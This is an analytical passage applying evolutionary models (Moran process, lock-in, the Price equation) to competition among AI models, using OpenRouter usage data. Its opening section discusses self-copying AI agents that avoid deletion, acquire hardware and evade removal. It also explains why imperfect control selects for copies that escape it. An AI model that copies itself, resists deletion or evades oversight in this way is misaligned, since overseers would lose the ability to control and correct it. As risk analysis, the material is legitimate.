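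Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem. They propose checking five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- It can start new copies on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes these inherited parts, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
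- Some versions do better than others, for example on benchmarks, in the market or at evading controls.
- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

The simulated market in which agents inherited rewritten prompts had inheritance, variation and selection, but a separate program did the copying. In an open environment, agents copying themselves would make the largest difference to the mathematics, because the rate of copying would depend on what each agent could do, such as find free hardware or avoid deletion. $r$ would then again depend mostly on the agent's type. Once the available hardware was full, one agent's copies would have to replace another's.

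Attempts to remove such agents would also select among them. According to the press release on the *PNAS* paper, any imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose defenders catch each copy with probability $c$ before it can make more. An otherwise identical version that is never caught has a relative fitness of $1/(1-c)$, which is 10 if defenders catch 90% of ordinary copies and 100 if they catch 99%.

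But stronger control also gives an evasive version fewer chances to arise. If defenders catch 60% of copies, a line that starts with one agent makes ten copies on average before it dies out. If they catch 90%, it makes 2.5. Imperfect control is therefore still useful, especially when it starts early, although any line that survives it will be harder to catch. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. The three researchers think this is too optimistic, because an efficient self-copying system would eventually take resources that people need.

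Self-copying would not restore every assumption of the Moran process. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find the code for them and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they take up resistance genes from unrelated species. Such an agent would have more than one parent, and its variations would be directed. Boudry and Friederich add that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection among them would again follow deliberate choices, now made by AI systems instead of humans.

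## Does one model take over, or do many stay in use?

No matter who decides which models spread, a Moran process without new variants must end with one type, because the only states it cannot leave are those with a single type. For example, with ten users and two equally good models, at most five changes in a row against the rarer model will eliminate it, and the chance of such a run is at least 1/32. The chance that both models are still in use is therefore at most 31/32 after five changes, 4% after 500, and 0.2% after 1,000.

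Takeover can still take a very long time. If two equally good models each start with half of the users, one takes over after about $N\ln 2$ generations on average, where $N$ is the number of users. For a million users who each reconsider their choice once a month, that is about 58,000 years. If one model is 10% better, takeover takes about 12 years.

### What keeps several models in use

New variants prevent a permanent takeover, as in the simulation of 512 users in which no model reached fixation. They also affect concentration, which economists often measure with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index equals the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same model. It is 1 if everyone uses one model and 0.1 if ten models have equal shares.

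Suppose all models are equally good, and each birth produces a completely new one with probability $u$. Trace two users' models back through the people they copied. In each generation, the two lines meet in a common ancestor with probability of about $2/N$, and one of them turns out to start with a new variant with probability of about $2u$. The users have the same model if the lines meet first, so the expected index is

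$$\frac{2/N}{2/N+2u} = \frac{1}{1+Nu}.$$

Here $Nu$ is the number of new variants per generation. With one new variant every ten generations, the index is 0.91, so one model usually dominates. With nine per generation, it is 0.1. If the number of releases depends on developers and not on the number of users, a larger market is no more varied than a smaller one. Differences in quality usually raise the index, because a better model spreads further than it would by chance.

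Models can also coexist because they suit different tasks. *Coexistence times in the Moran process with environmental heterogeneity* (Svoboda, Tkadlec and colleagues, 2023) considers a population split into two equal groups of size $N$. Each type has an advantage in one group and initially fills that group. A copy lands in the other group with probability $\mu$ and otherwise stays in its parent's group. If $\mu$ is at least 1/2, the number of steps before one type takes over grows only as a power of $N$. If $\mu$ is below 1/2, it grows exponentially with $N$. For $N = 100$, this is roughly the difference between $100^2$, or 10,000, steps and $2^{100}$ steps, a number with 31 digits.

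A type that has become rare tends to recover if fewer than half of its copies cross between the groups, because enough of them stay where it has the advantage. This threshold is the same however large the advantage is. With a 10% advantage, a rare type grows by about 5% per generation if one copy in 20 crosses, by 0.7% if a quarter do, and not at all if half do.

A coding model and a writing model could both last almost indefinitely if programmers mostly copy programmers and writers mostly copy writers. If everyone copies everyone, each model's average over all tasks matters more. *Environmental fitness heterogeneity in the Moran process* (2017) shows that in large populations, selection favours a variant only if its average reproductive rate across environments exceeds the resident's. *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (2026) finds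 that varied environments may change fixation probabilities only modestly but can greatly slow fixation. In some of its one-dimensional simulations, populations stayed at about half of each type.

A third possibility is that users hold several models at once, so one model can gain users without another losing them. Suppose each user of a model recommends it to random people at rate $b$ per month, anyone who receives a recommendation and doesn't have the model adopts it, and each user drops it at rate $d$ per month. The share of people who have the model settles at $1 - d/b$, where gains and losses balance. With $d = 0.1$, a model with $b = 0.5$ settles at 80% of people and one with $b = 0.25$ at 60%, and neither level depends on the other model. Chance could still eliminate either model, but in a large population this would take an extremely long time.

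Everyone could even use the same two models, which makes "fixation" ambiguous when it refers to users. The models still compete for each task, so a model's share of the work is a better test of takeover than its number of users.

Switching costs, in contrast, mostly change the speed of the process. In the imitation model with the Fermi rule, suppose that a new model is better by $\Delta$ and that switching in either direction costs $k$. The new model's relative fitness is then

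$$r = \frac{1+e^{\beta(k+\Delta)}}{1+e^{\beta(k-\Delta)}}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, a user who meets someone using the new model has a 52% chance of switching to it. A switching cost of 3 lowers that chance to 5%, but raises $r$ from 1.11 to 1.21 because it deters switches to the worse model slightly more, proportionally, than switches to the better one. The new model therefore spreads more slowly, but its chance of taking over a large population from a single user rises from about 10% to 17%. Switching costs prevent a takeover only if they stop people from switching altogether. Any mix of the two models is then a possible end state, and only new users can change each model's share.

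### What OpenRouter's records show

The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, which routes requests to more than 400 models. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analysed 380 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processed between January 2024 and April 2026. The average account used more than five models, and seven in ten accounts used at least two providers.

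These figures overstate how many models people use side by side. Each version counts as a separate model, so someone who moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 used two. Only 60% of accounts ever used two or more models, a smaller share than used two providers, so "provider" probably means a company that hosts models, not one that makes them. Accounts used at least two models on only about a third of their active days, and the median account sent 93% of its tokens to one model. Applications built on OpenRouter concentrated their use even more. In the latest month, only 36% used two or more models, and the median application sent all its tokens to one.

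OpenRouter is also an unusual part of the market. It carries about 2% of the world's tokens, and Borri and colleagues say that developers and sophisticated users are probably overrepresented. Its records probably exaggerate both variety and turnover, because these users can switch models easily and people who want only one model have little reason to use a router. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) add in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that OpenRouter's figures are skewed towards models without an API elsewhere. Both large studies also have commercial ties. Borri and colleagues used data under licence from OpenRouter, and *State of AI* by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) has authors from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

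Aubakirova and colleagues found that some groups of early users stay with a model. Of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% were still using it in the fifth month. People who started later left much faster. The researchers suggest that a new model sometimes solves a problem that no earlier model could, and that users with this problem then build their systems around that model. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no such lasting group. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, perhaps after trying alternatives.

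The data don't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. People who try a model at its launch may be more committed users, and those who arrive later soon have newer models to choose from. The 40% groups are also unusual. In Borri and colleagues' data, which cover more than 18 million first uses of a model, about 5% of accounts were still active on the same model in the twelfth week. Counting activity by week rather than by month gives a lower figure, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

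There is some evidence that models occupy different niches. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. But these niches can shift quickly. During 2025, science fell from more than half of OpenAI's tokens to less than 15%.

Shares of total use have changed a lot. The table shows the share of OpenRouter's tokens that went to closed models, which are available only through a company's service. The figures for all closed models come from Borri and colleagues, except the mid-2025 figure, which is from a study cited in Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Taboga's own estimates cover only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

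| Date | All closed models | Closed models of the four US companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 16% | |
| January 2025 | | 64% |
| May to September 2025 | about 80% | |
| January 2026 | | 62% |
| April 2026 | 52% | |
| July 2026 | | 23% |

The fall from about 80% in mid-2025 to 23% in July 2026 compares shares defined in two different ways, but the fall from 62% to 23% in six months uses a single definition. The four companies' closed models processed nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, while all other models processed about 16 times as many. With generations of one month, this corresponds to a relative fitness of about 1.33 for the other models, a 33% advantage compared with 10% in most of the earlier examples. The advantage may not have been constant, since companies released new models and changed prices during this time.

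Apparent equilibria have also been short-lived. At the end of 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues described open models' share of tokens as settled at roughly 30%, but by April 2026 it was 48%.

### Early chance and lock-in

A model may also take over because its popularity makes it better. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studies technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can then lock a market into one technology, even if another would have been better.

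The mechanism is easiest to follow in an earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Suppose programmers prefer model A and writers prefer model B. Equal numbers of both arrive in random order, and each person chooses once and keeps that model. Every adoption makes a model more useful to later adopters, so new programmers choose B once it leads by ten users, and new writers choose A once it leads by 30.

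At first, programmers choose A and writers choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random. Once either model has the lead it needs, everyone chooses it, and the lead can only grow. If A needs a lead of $L_A$ and B needs a lead of $L_B$, A wins with probability

$$\frac{L_B}{L_A+L_B},$$

which is 10/40, or 25%, in the example. Lock-in happens after $L_A L_B$ adoptions on average, or 300. Someone who knew everyone's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one model would win, but not which.

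Under drift, the winner is also determined by chance, but a lead does not reinforce itself. To see the difference, suppose 100 users copy one another according to the Fermi rule with $\beta = 1$, and each model's payoff rises by 0.5 as its share of users grows from zero to 100%.

| Users at the start | Chance of takeover by drift | Chance with increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00002% |
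| 40 | 40% | 16% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 60% | 84% |
| 75 | 75% | 99% |

Increasing returns also protect the winner, because a newcomer has to overcome its popularity as well as its quality. After fixation by drift, an equally good newcomer has a $1/N$ chance of taking over, and a better one can still spread. *The interplay of selection and dormancy in a Moran model* (2026) describes a similar outcome in biology, "founder control", in which the type that establishes itself first keeps its place.

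Lock-in can also be much faster than fixation by drift. In Arthur's model it takes about 300 adoptions whether the market has a thousand potential users or a billion, whereas the time to fixation by drift grows with population size. The losing model can stay in use, because its early adopters keep it. Its share tends to zero only because everyone who arrives later chooses the other one.

AI companies have some of the advantages that Arthur describes. A popular service collects more conversations and corrections to learn from, and other companies build more tools around it. Taboga also lists things that make a service hard to leave, such as users' chat history, connections to other software, and prompts and tests written for one model. But customers can still switch. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

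Popularity can also make a model less attractive. After releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot AI didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand and temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. If popularity brings diminishing returns like these, Arthur's model predicts a shared market, because people move to technologies with fewer users. Technologies can also share a market if the benefits of popularity level off.

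At least one early lead on OpenRouter did not last. Two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, once processed more than half of all tokens that went to open models. By late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, no open model had more than a quarter. This is evidence against lock-in among developers who can switch easily, but weaker evidence about people whose chatbot has stored years of their conversations. Arthur's model assumes that adopters never switch and that nobody sets prices strategically, and neither assumption holds for AI models.

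Dominance alone would not prove lock-in either. According to a FindLaw entry on path dependence, the term implies being stuck with something worse than an available alternative, so a model that dominates because it is better would not qualify.

### One version, one company or one ancestor

Whether one model is taking over also depends on whether each version or each company counts as a type. Versions lose their positions quickly. In the last 90 days of the data analysed by Borri and colleagues, on average 58% of the ten models with the most tokens were still in the top ten after four weeks, and 35% after twelve. Companies kept their positions longer, with 85% of the top ten still there after twelve weeks. Rankings by number of requests were steadier, with 80% of models and 90% of companies remaining, so a few heavy users may account for much of the turnover in tokens.

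Concentration also depends on the unit. One divided by the Herfindahl index gives the number of equally sized competitors that would produce the same concentration. The table gives this number for OpenRouter, calculated from the indices that Borri and colleagues report.

| Shares of | January 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, by model | 9.5 | 30 |
| Tokens, by company | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Spending, by model | 10.3 | 10.4 |
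| Spending, by company | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Use has spread across more models while spending has become concentrated in fewer companies. Both are possible because prices differ; in April 2026, closed models received 52% of tokens but 85% of spending. A company can also keep its position by replacing its own models, so versions can turn over rapidly while companies' positions stay stable.

The answer changes again when models are grouped by shared ancestry. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69% of new derived models on Hugging Face were built on Alibaba's Qwen family by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Use of open models on OpenRouter was more evenly divided, with DeepSeek at 31% and Xiaomi at 27% in January 2026. Meta's recorded share there had fallen from 37% to zero in a year, meaning that none of its models made the monthly top ten, but its Llama family was still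 the basis of 11% of new derived models.

The choice between counting versions and counting ancestors also affects download figures. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, LM Studio Community had the largest share of downloads of any publisher in Longpre and colleagues' data, at 16%. It republishes other developers' models in compressed form, so for some analyses Longpre and colleagues credit each download to the original model's developer instead.

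Qwen's 69% share covers only new models, and older ones remain available, so the share is not close to fixation. But a model family can spread through a population even if no single version does. In the simulated market, for example, all the agents descended from one founder but had different prompts. Models that compete for users may therefore share weaknesses inherited from the same ancestor.

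## Which results can be proved without the failed assumptions?

Several results about selection and drift need fewer assumptions than Moran's formula. Two appeared earlier: the survival of a single line in a population without a size limit, and Haldane's approximation, which allows individuals to leave very unequal numbers of copies. More general results cover variants that are no better than the resident, variants that are slightly better, and changes in a population's average trait. Most of these allow many places to change at once, and the Price equation, which describes changes in the average trait, also doesn't need a fixed population size.

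### Equally good variants

Suppose a reviewer and three readers each use one AI model. In half of all steps, the readers all switch to the reviewer's model at the same time. In the other half, the reviewer switches to the model of a random reader. Nobody considers quality. If one reader starts with a new model, its chance of spreading to all four people is less than 1/4, because the reviewer has more influence than a reader.

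To find the exact chance, give each place a weight for its long-run influence, as with the hub and leaves of a star. Let $e_{ij}$ be the probability that a copy from place $i$ fills place $j$ in one step. The weights $v_i$ add up to 1 and satisfy

$$v_i\sum_j e_{ji} = \sum_j e_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The left side is the expected weight that the occupant of place $i$ loses by being replaced, and the right side is the expected weight it gains through its copies. For a reader, this gives $\tfrac12 v_{\text{reader}} = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 v_{\text{reviewer}}$, so the reviewer has three times the weight of a reader. The weights are therefore 1/2 for the reviewer and 1/6 for each reader.

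The new model starts with a weighted share of 1/6. In the next step, this falls to zero with probability 1/2, rises to 2/3 with probability 1/6 (if the reviewer picks up the new model), and otherwise stays the same. The average is still 1/6. Because gains and losses balance for every place, the expected weighted share never changes. The process must end with a share of 0 or 1, so the expected final share equals the new model's probability of taking over (fixation), which is therefore 1/6.

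A variant that is neither better nor worse than the others takes over with a probability equal to its weighted starting share. Allen and McAvoy prove this for any replacement rule, including rules that replace any number of individuals at once.

A place's weight can differ greatly from its share of users. If the readers follow the reviewer in nine steps out of ten, the reviewer's weight is 90%, however many readers there are. A company that serves many people but always copies its competitors' choices would have little weight.

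In the model that Alexandre and colleagues study, a single neutral variant in a population of $N$ has a $1/N$ chance of taking over, regardless of what fraction of the population each step replaces. But that fraction does affect the speed of drift. The probability that two random individuals are of different types falls twice as fast per generation when individuals are replaced one at a time as when everyone is replaced at once. In a population of 1,000, it halves in about 350 generations when individuals are replaced one at a time and about 690 when everyone is replaced at once.

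The proof still needs a fixed number of places, no further variants, and at least one place from which a type can spread to all the others. Two markets with no contact fail this last condition. Replacement must also not depend on type. This is a stronger requirement than equal quality, because increasing returns violate it even between equally good models.

### Slightly better variants

When fitness does matter, the weighted share no longer stays the same on average. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, show that the fixation probability is then

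$$\rho = \text{weighted starting share} + \text{sum of all later expected changes due to selection}.$$

This is exact for selection of any strength. The final share is the starting share plus every change along the way, and its expected value is the fixation probability, as before. The later changes are hard to calculate because they depend on which mixtures of types the population passes through. When fitness differences are small, McAvoy and Allen avoid this problem by using the mixtures that would occur under drift alone.

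The Moran process shows how this works. Let $x$ be the variant's share and $s = r-1$ its advantage. If a copy can also replace its own parent, selection raises the expected share by about $s\,x(1-x)/N$ per step. Under drift alone, the expected value of $x(1-x)$ shrinks by a fraction $2/N^2$ per step, so it adds up to $x_0(1-x_0)N^2/2$ over the whole process, where $x_0$ is the starting share. Multiplying the two gives

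$$\rho \approx x_0 + \frac{Ns}{2}\,x_0(1-x_0).$$

In the earlier example of ten companies, a new model with a 10% advantage starts at one of them. The approximation gives it a 0.145 chance of taking over, close to the exact 0.148. If 1,000 users switch separately and 100 of them start with the new model, the same formula gives 4.6, which is impossible for a probability. The approximation works only when $s$ is not much larger than $1/N$.

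The method also works when each step replaces several individuals. In the model of Alexandre and colleagues, where each step replaces a fraction $f$ of a large population, it leads to the same formula with $Ns/(2-f)$ in place of $Ns/2$. The starting point can be any set of places, or a set chosen at random from several, so the method covers a developer who launches a model with many users at once.

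On a network, McAvoy and Allen's method requires much less calculation than an exact solution. A network with 100 places and two types has $2^{100}$ possible arrangements, but the method needs on the order of $100^2$, or 10,000, linear equations if fitness depends only on an individual's own type. It can also handle fitness that depends on other individuals, but the number of equations grows quickly with the number of individuals whose types matter jointly. The equations also show who competes with whom. For example, *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) finds that under death-birth updating, variants two links apart affect each other's success because they compete for the same vacancy between them.

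Allen and McAvoy also prove a result that holds for strong selection, provided new variants are rare. Selection favours a type, meaning that the type has a higher fixation probability, exactly when its long-run share is larger than the supply of new variants alone would produce. A favoured type can still be the less common one if developers release the other type more often. In the example of ten companies, the better model holds the market 70% of the time if both models return equally often after they are lost. If the worse model returns four times as often, the better one holds the market only 37% of the time. Selection still favours the better model, since its share would be 20% if the two were equally good.

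The framework has limits that matter for AI models. It requires a fixed number of places and a fixed pattern of influence between them, and its results cover only two types at a time. It also needs one consistent set of weights. If influence flows differently when everyone uses the old model than when everyone uses the new one, each situation can have its own weights, and Allen and McAvoy see no obvious way to reconcile them. This could happen if a successful company used its position to change how models reach users. Allen and McAvoy suggest adding variables for the environment or the network, with rules for how these change, but warn that even basic results may then be hard to prove.

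Large populations need a different approximation. Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process*, let the population grow while payoffs count for less and less in fitness. If the influence of payoffs shrinks more slowly than $1/N$, chance disappears in the limit, and the share $x_i$ of each type follows

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(\pi_i-\bar\pi),$$

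where $\pi_i$ is the type's payoff and $\bar\pi$ the population's average. This is the replicator equation. It allows any number of types, and payoffs may depend on which other types are present. The proof keeps the fixed population size and the single replacements of the Moran process, and no new types appear. The equation also cannot describe the early loss of a variant with only a few copies, because it leaves out chance.

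### Where new variants arise

In the simplest case, neutral variants replace one another at the same rate $u$ at which they arise per birth. The general rule follows from the weights. If $A_i$ neutral variants start at place $i$ in some period, and each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives, the expected number of takeovers is

$$\sum_i A_i v_i.$$

Suppose developers release 12 equally good models, one after another, in the market with one reviewer and three readers. If each model starts with a random person, three of them take over on average. If nine start with the reviewer and three with readers, the average rises to 9 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 5. It rises because more models start with the reviewer, who has the most influence, even though the models are no better.

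In biology, where variants arise depends on births, because each birth is an opportunity for a copying error. Allen and colleagues show that neutral turnover is faster than $u$ exactly when the places with more frequent replacement also tend to have more weight. If every place gives birth equally often, turnover can't exceed $u$. Without that restriction, it can be anything from zero to almost $Nu$.

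Only a population with a single source can reach the upper extreme. If one of ten companies leads and the other nine only copy it, a neutral change at the leader eventually reaches everyone, while a change at a follower never spreads. If half of all births replace the leader's own model with a new version and the other half are copies made by the followers, ten births produce $5u$ changes at the leader on average, so turnover is five times the usual rate. If the leader accounts for only one birth in 20, turnover is half the usual rate. With two leaders who copy each other, turnover among ten companies can't exceed $5u$.

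The mouse intestine is a real example of slow turnover. A crypt replaces nearly all of its roughly 250 cells daily, but only changes in the slowly renewed ring of stem cells described earlier can last. Neutral changes should therefore take over a crypt at a rate of $0.1u$ per day, a tenth of the rate for a well-mixed population with the same turnover. Allen and colleagues report that this rate agrees with measurements of a genetic marker.

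They also applied the theory to 973 small Twitter networks, each consisting of the accounts that one person follows. In their model, a random follower adopts an idea from someone they follow and occasionally changes it into a new one. Turnover averaged $0.557u$ and exceeded $u$ in only 2% of the networks. People who follow many others receive, and therefore change, many ideas, but they soon replace them with other ideas they receive. The spread of ideas on these real networks was calculated, not observed. The result also depends on where ideas arise, because turnover would be exactly $u$ on every network if everyone produced new ideas equally often.

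This assumption is especially doubtful for AI models, because a developer can release many models of its own without adopting many of its competitors'. Release records would be a better guide to $A_i$ than the rate at which users switch.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of any trait changes between two dates. Suppose two AI models each have half of all use, and the trait is their score on a test. Model A scores 0.2 and its use stays constant. Model B scores 0.6 and its use grows by 50%. At the end of the period, developers replace each model with a successor designed to score 0.1 higher.

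| | Model A | Model B | Average over all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 50% | 50% | |
| Score at the start | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Growth factor | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Share at the end | 40% | 60% | |
| Old scores with the new shares | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Successors' scores with the new shares | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.54 |

The average score rises by 0.14. Selection adds 0.04, because the model with the higher score grew faster, and design adds 0.10. In general,

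$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is a model's trait, $w$ its growth factor, and $\Delta z$ the difference between the model and its successors. A bar marks an average, and all averages use the starting shares. The covariance in the first term measures how far higher scores go together with faster growth. In the example it is 0.05, and dividing by the average growth factor of 1.25 gives 0.04. The second term, usually called transmission, is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by growth.

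The equation holds for any numbers, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. If $q_i$ and $q_i'$ are the shares before and after, the change in the average is

$$\sum_i q_i'(z_i+\Delta z_i)-\sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i+\sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i.$$

The first sum is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. Neither term requires a fixed population, rare variants, undirected changes or single replacements. In the example, total use grew by 25%. A model can also remain in use throughout the period, since *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts a surviving individual among its own offspring.

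The Price equation doesn't require parenthood to be biological. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to songs by comparing one group of people with a later group whom they influenced. A merged model could likewise count as partly the offspring of each model it was merged from. The equation needs an additional term for models trained from scratch, which have no parent in the earlier population.

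The equation always holds, and for the same reason it predicts nothing by itself. If B again grew 1.5 times as fast as A in the next period, selection would raise the average by about 0.037. If A's developer instead cut its price, and A's use grew by half while B's stayed constant, selection would lower the average by 0.04. Both outcomes satisfy the equation, and the first period's figures don't show which to expect. Critics have called the equation trivial because it restates information that its user already has. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* rejects this criticism but accepts that the equation makes no predictions about the next generation.

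The equation doesn't identify causes either. The selection term would still be 0.04 even if Model B grew because a phone maker chose it as the default. *Price's equation made clear* points out that only some covariances describe selection. Even a covariance that does can include luck, because it is calculated from the growth that actually occurred.

The split between selection and design is also partly a convention. Suppose only B's successor improves, so the average rises from 0.40 to 0.50. By the formula above, selection adds 0.04 and design adds 0.06. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses another version, which pairs growth with the offspring's trait instead of the parent's, so selection and design add 0.05 each. The total is the same, but a claim that design accounts for most of an improvement could depend on the version used.

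### What would have to be measured

To calculate each position's weight, researchers would need to know whose example or decision each switch followed. OpenRouter's records show that an account changed models but not why. Researchers would also have to check that two models are neutral, for instance by making each the default for a random half of users and seeing whether people leave both equally often.

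The approximation for small fitness differences needs an estimate of $s$. If a variant gains and loses users in the ratio $r$ to 1, its advantage is $s = r - 1$, and it takes roughly $16/s^2$ recorded gains and losses to distinguish a small advantage from none at two standard errors. An advantage of 10% takes about 1,600. But among a million separate users, the approximation is reliable only for advantages of about one in a million or less, and detecting an advantage of one in a million would take about 16 trillion recorded gains and losses. The method is therefore more useful where a few companies choose for everyone else than in a mass market. For a mass market, the replicator equation needs estimates of how each model's growth changes with its competitors' shares.

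To measure neutral turnover, researchers would need a harmless trait that passes from model to model, such as an arbitrary habit of wording that users don't notice. They could record where each new version of the habit first appeared and how often a new version spread to all models in use.

The Price equation comes closest to being usable with existing data. It requires each model's parents, its score on the trait, and its share of use at two dates. Hugging Face records parents and downloads for many open models, but downloads are a poor measure of use. OpenRouter records use but not parents. Combining the two sources could separate selection from design for some open models over a past period. A forecast would also require evidence of what causes growth, which researchers could get by changing a price or a default for a random group of users.
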